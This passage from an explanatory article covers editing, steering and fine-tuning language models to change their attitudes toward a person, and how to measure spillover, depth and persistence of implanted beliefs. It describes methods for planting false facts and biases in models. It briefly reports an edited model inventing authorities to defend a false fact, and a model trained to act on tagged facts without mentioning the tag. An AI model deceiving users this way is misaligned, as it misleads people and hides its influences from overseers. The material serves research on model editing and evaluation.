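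That training rewarded a party's preferences across many issues, a much stronger signal than training a different attitude toward one person. The result suggests being careful about what the training examples contain, more than about the attitude itself. If a developer corrects an unfair view of a senator with answers that defend the senator's votes, the model may learn to defend the policies too. Examples about the senator's punctuality or treatment of staff would be less likely to have that effect.

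### Matters with no connection

The most surprising claims are about spread to topics unrelated to the edit. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited models to give a single stereotyped answer, such as naming the girl as the student who is bad at maths. They then asked the models unrelated questions whose only fair answer is "unknown", such as which of two latecomers to a meeting is the secretary. In Llama 3 8B, a ROME edit containing a gender stereotype raised the bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

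ROME and fine-tuning raised the scores much more than putting the stereotyped sentence in the prompt did. Performance on tests of general ability hardly changed. After ROME edits of this kind, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 62.0% on yes–no knowledge questions and stayed at 99.6% on maths problems, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the rise in the other scores.

However, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as biased whenever it named someone instead of saying that the answer was unknown, and the edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer. The model may have just learned to stop saying "unknown", which would raise the score for every group even if its guesses followed no stereotype. An edit that replaced "unknown" with a harmless definite answer would be the right control. If that edit raised the race score just as much, the spread would be due to the model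 answering less cautiously rather than becoming more prejudiced.

The same confusion could arise with attitudes. Many assistants avoid judging politicians, and an edit that makes a model call one senator honest might also make it more willing to judge everyone. Its ratings of other senators would then move away from neutral in both directions, even though the edit hadn't made it warmer toward any of them. Counting refusals and neutral answers separately would reveal this.

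Fine-tuning can also cause changes with no sensible pattern. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5 32B to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. They expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and had both answer nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Both versions occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, although the original model almost always gave it 9. Both also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original gave 5.

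The first of these changes is a move to the right and the second is a move to the left. Both versions made both moves, so the politics of a region don't seem to have spread from its teams to the model's beliefs. Narrow training on short answers may have made the model's ratings more erratic. An experiment on attitudes should therefore include a model trained on the same amount of irrelevant material. Otherwise, researchers may mistake such disruption for spillover.

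### Forecasting the side effects

It would help to know, before making a change, which judgments it will disturb. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that this is partly possible for steering. They listed 67 behaviours of an assistant, such as thoroughness and refusal, and steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters toward each behaviour they could reliably control. Another model then scored the resulting text from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

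Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation: steering tended to make answers either longer and more helpful or shorter and blunter. A vector meant to make a model warmer toward a senator might do this too, so a researcher should check that the answers haven't just become longer.

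The side effects were often lopsided. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same from *A* to *B* as from *B* to *A*. Across the three models, it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

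This seems to conflict with Kozlowski and Boutyline, who found that cosine similarity predicts side effects well. The results probably differ because Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a single word and asked for a one-word judgment of it, while Ong and colleagues steered whole conversations and scored long answers. Cosine similarity may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a senator's ratings for honesty and competence will move together, but a poor guide to how the model's writing about the senator will change.

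Ong and colleagues' own forecast takes account of what later layers do to a push. They learn a linear map *W* from ordinary text, without any steering, that predicts the activations four or five layers later from the activations where they steer. They also train a probe *r* to read each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along *v* is

forecast = (*Wv*) · *r*

A two-dimensional example shows how this allows for lopsided effects. Suppose behaviour *A* has the direction (1, 0), behaviour *B* has the direction (0, 1), and the probes use the same directions. The two directions have a cosine similarity of zero. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.4, 1), steering toward *A* raises *B* by 0.5, while steering toward *B* lowers *A* by 0.4.

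For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well. Averaging how much each behaviour had changed under other steering vectors identified the largest effects more accurately, but that requires a lot of steering first.

All 67 behaviours concern how an assistant conducts itself, so the method hasn't been tried on attitudes toward people. Adapting it would be simple. The vector *v* would represent warmth toward one senator, and each colleague would have a separate probe for the model's rating of them. Unlike CLaRE, the method would predict whether each colleague's rating will rise or fall. If it were as accurate as it is for behaviours, about a quarter of its strongest predictions would get the direction wrong, so a researcher could use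 it to choose which colleagues to check but would still have to check them. It might work for weight edits too, since a ROME edit also adds to the activation at the senator's name, but Ong and colleagues tested only steering.

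## Checking that an edit has worked

To check an edit, a developer has to know what the edited model should say, which is easy for the edited question but hard for most others. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their other beliefs when they learn something new. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, and the paper describes 12 difficulties in editing language models.

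New information can often be true in several different ways. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, so two models could reasonably respond to the same edit in different ways. An edit usually comes without a source, evidence or a conversation that would help to interpret it.

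The paper's experiment avoids these problems by using a simplified world in which researchers can calculate the right answers. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on sentences in which some facts made others likely. For example, a person educated at a school of architecture was probably an architect. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probability of each occupation after an edit to the person's education. The edits themselves always succeeded, but when another fact about the same subject should have changed as a likely consequence, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. A larger model might do better.

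### The politician and the policies

Suppose an edit makes a model think better of a senator. Logic doesn't require it to think better of the senator's bill as well, but probability might. Say the model expects 60% of bills by competent senators to work, and 40% of bills by incompetent ones. If the edit raises its estimate that this senator is competent from 0.3 to 0.8, its estimate that the bill will work should rise too:

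before: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

after: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The argument against this is that a model should judge a bill on its contents. Once the model has the text and the cost estimates, knowing who wrote the bill adds little. Many reasons for thinking better of a senator also have no bearing on policy. For example, being cleared of falsifying expenses doesn't make a senator more likely to be right about farm subsidies.

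Both answers can be correct, because "think better of the senator" doesn't give the reason for the edit. If the edit concerns competence and the model knows little about the bill, a small rise in its opinion of the bill is an entailed change. If the edit concerns honesty, or removes a dislike that had no basis, the same rise is spillover. For a well-known bill, the safer default is to expect no change, since the model has plenty of other evidence. Before making the edit, the developer should write down the reason for it and the change expected for each person and issue. Otherwise, the developer can too easily explain any change afterwards as one the edit entailed.

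### How deep an implanted belief goes

An edited model may give the intended answer but abandon it at the first objection. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with 24 false facts, ranging from the plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared AlphaEdit, training on invented documents, and the best of 20 persuasive system prompts.

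Some of Slocum and colleagues' tests checked whether the model used the fact without a reminder, for example in the questions about bakeries described earlier or in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

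| Test | Best prompt | AlphaEdit | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in tasks and estimates | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Being told to doubt its training | Belief falls sharply | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Mostly keeps the fact |

One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. A model that had this claim in its prompt repeated it until the researchers told it to doubt its training. It then correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents still gave the false result. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

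Training on documents worked less well for absurd facts. The more probable the original model found a false answer, the better the method tended to work (*r*² near 0.6 on most measures). If the same is true of attitudes, it will be easier to make a model admire an obscure senator than a notorious one. When the documents were all paraphrases of one text, the model still did well on direct questions but did much worse on indirect ones than when the documents varied. A developer who trained a model on thousands of versions of one flattering profile might therefore find that it rates the person highly when asked directly but otherwise changes little.

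These experiments did not target attitudes, and Slocum and colleagues list "non-factual, normative beliefs" among the things their work leaves out. The fact about Johnson comes closest to an attitude, because in it he refuses $200 million out of loyalty to the PGA Tour, but they don't report how the model rated him afterwards. Asking the model to rate him would be an easy test of the computation hypothesis, which predicts a warmer rating.

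Other work suggests that documents can affect values, though perhaps less deeply. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on the description. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on direct questions about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect how a model handled a practical task. None of these experiments involved named people, but they are a good reason to test an edit with loosely related questions and practical tasks as well as direct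 questions.

### The target

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that measurement is the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs. So no single question can settle whether an edit worked. The developer should start with what the model writes freely about the senator, scored as in the baseline, and add practical tasks where the attitude could affect the result, such as drafting a conference introduction for the senator or choosing three people for an ethics panel from ten candidates with similar records.

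An edit should be checked with a different measure from the one used to guide it. An edit tuned to produce a rating of 5 out of 7 will probably produce a 5, whatever else it changes. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They then rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This behavior was also their main measure of belief, and they warn that rewarding it makes the measure harder to trust.

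The next tests use paraphrases that the developer didn't use for the edit, and then other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained only on English documents, but the resulting false beliefs were just as strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This result may not extend to weight edits, because edits to individual facts have often failed to transfer between English and Chinese. Since a model's attitude can differ between languages even before an edit, the developer should compare each language with its own baseline.

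Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question didn't weaken the trained-in beliefs, but that test didn't cover long conversations. A developer should also bring up the senator after 20 or 30 turns about something else, and in conversations where the model is playing a character. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that a model may imitate many different speakers, so it can be unclear whose belief an edit has changed.

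Training examples can change how a model plays a role without changing its attitudes outside that role. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim was true, the model didn't hold the belief once they removed the prompt. Examples in which the model plays a campaign spokesperson and praises a senator might similarly change only how it plays a spokesperson.

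### Persistence under challenge

In Sutradhar and Roger's challenge, the user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative sources contradict it. When challenged, a model given facts in its prompt abandoned them more often than models trained on documents about a single fact abandoned theirs. The wording of the challenge should vary. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, by Du, Kümpel and colleagues, distinguishes 17 ways users express a belief, which differ in form, evidence, certainty and tone.

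Challenges can also move a model that nobody has edited. Slocum and colleagues gave their models web search results that contradicted the implanted fact, and belief fell substantially. But results supporting the false fact moved the original model about as far in the other direction, so much of the fall came from a general readiness to trust search results. The developer should therefore put the same challenge to the unedited model and calculate

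share kept = (edited − unedited) after the challenge / (edited − unedited) before it

Suppose the senator's rating is −0.40 in the unedited model and 0.10 in the edited one, and a hostile challenge lowers them to −0.50 and −0.10. The gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40, so 80% of the edit's effect remains. If we looked only at the edited model, whose rating fell by 0.20, we would think 40% of the effect was lost.

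An edit has also failed if the model's rating never changes in response to evidence. If the user supplies a court judgment showing that the senator took bribes, the rating should fall about as far as it would for a comparable colleague.

### Facts, other people and issues

The developer should then repeat the biographical questions from before the edit, scoring flattering and damaging facts separately from neutral ones. The developer should also check every factual claim in the model's free descriptions, because a model can invent support for what it has learned. One model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments made up authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. An edited model might similarly credit the senator with a reform that never happened.

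The next things to check, after the facts, are the senator's associates, rivals and issues, which should include some issues that the training examples never mention. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's wider ideology, even when the training text is dry and written by people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 147 questions and answers from right-leaning think tanks, or 92 from left-leaning ones, most of them plain explanations of policy. They ran the training only once on each corpus, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a sober tone in the training examples doesn't guarantee that an edit will leave the model's politics unchanged.

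Unrelated people come last in this group. The developer should choose people who weren't among the controls used to calculate the baseline, because subtracting the controls' average would hide any change they share. The following figures are invented, and each change has a 95% margin of ±0.03:

| Person | Change in rating | Share of the target's change |
|---|---|---|
| Senator (the target) | 0.50 | 100% |
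| Running mate | 0.10 | 0.10/0.50 = 20% |
| Unrelated control | 0.02 | 0.02/0.50 = 4% |

The senator's rating clearly rose. The control's change lies within the margin, so it is indistinguishable from zero, but a true rise of up to 0.05 (10% of the target's) remains possible. The running mate's rating rose by somewhere between 0.07 and 0.13, or about 14–26% of the senator's change. It also rose by 0.08 more than the control's, and the margin for that difference is

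√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.04

so a general increase in warmth can't explain all of it.

The running mate's rating may have risen because the model links the two politicians, or because the edit affected everyone in their party. These figures can't separate the two explanations, but measuring the rating of a party colleague with no ties to the senator would help. Measuring a rival's rating would show whether some ratings fell. The figures also can't show whether the rise is a fault, because the running mate's rating should rise too if the edit corrected a false story about the whole campaign.

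Shares are misleading when the edit is weak. If the senator's rating had moved by only 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the running mate's would also be 20%, but with a margin of error of 0.03 it could not be distinguished from noise. As in an audit, checking many people also produces false alarms. With 40 unrelated names and a 95% margin, the developer should expect about two false alarms and retest any flagged names with new wordings.

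Edits made by training also need the control described earlier, a copy of the model trained on irrelevant text. *What happens when you train models on false facts* looks at whether a false fact shifts related beliefs, and uses three datasets with different levels of truthfulness as controls.

### General ability and the internal reading

An edit can make a model like the senator but also make it worse at other tasks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured this damage for 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models. They compared fluency, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following with the unsteered model's results on the same prompts. Any steering method that produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more damage overall. Damage generally grew with the strength of the effect, so a developer should use the weakest setting that achieves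 the intended change.

Standard tests can miss some kinds of damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated

separation = average *P*("real") for 24 real things − average *P*("real") for 24 fictional things

Models trained on documents about a single false fact were worse at this than the original model, although their scores on three standard tests hardly changed. Another useful check is how often the model brings up the senator for no reason. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had won unanimous backing, and it mentioned ALS treatments when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Their final training method reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them.

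The internal reading comes last because it is the hardest to interpret. The developer measures the senator's position on the valence direction before and after the edit, relative to the controls. If the edit was a steering vector along that same direction, a shift in this measurement isn't evidence that the edit worked, since adding 0.4*u* raises *u* · *h* by exactly 0.4. In that case, the developer should measure at a later layer or use a direction found with different texts.

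A shift in the reading is also weak evidence that the edit will hold up under pressure. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. It classified most of the false facts as true whether the model had learned them from documents or only been given them in a prompt, yet the model abandoned the prompted beliefs under pressure.

They then tried a stricter test, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and training a probe to separate the true from the false. On subjects left out of its training, the probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events. A similar test for attitudes could make a model warm toward 20 senators and train a probe to distinguish them from 20 it was already warm toward. If the probe worked on senators left out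 of its training, that would show that the edit had left a trace. But the trace might only reflect the style of the training text, so it wouldn't prove that the new attitude was shallow.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for doubts that a model doesn't express. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they favour, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. A developer could look for "corrupt" and "dishonest" while the edited model praises the senator. The same measurement for a colleague whom the model already liked would show how strongly such words appear anyway.

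### Signs of a failed edit

Average scores can hide failures that are obvious in the text, so someone should read a sample of the answers. Four signs are worth looking for:

- Slogans. The model uses the same phrase of praise whether the question is about the senator's honesty, voting record or childhood. Under challenge it may also become vague. Slocum and colleagues' models often defended a false fact by saying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding".
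- Missing evidence. The model gives a verdict but no reasons, or reasons that support the old verdict. Asking for reasons may not be enough. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the fine-tuned models varied in how willing they were to justify their most unusual answers. The unedited model should answer the same questions, in case it never gave reasons either.
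- Contradiction. The model rates the senator 6 out of 7 and then writes a cold description, or praises the senator but ranks them last among their peers. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.
- Reversion. The old attitude returns after an objection, late in a long conversation or after further training, as many of the athletes' real sports did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. A developer who continues to train the model should therefore repeat the checks after each round.
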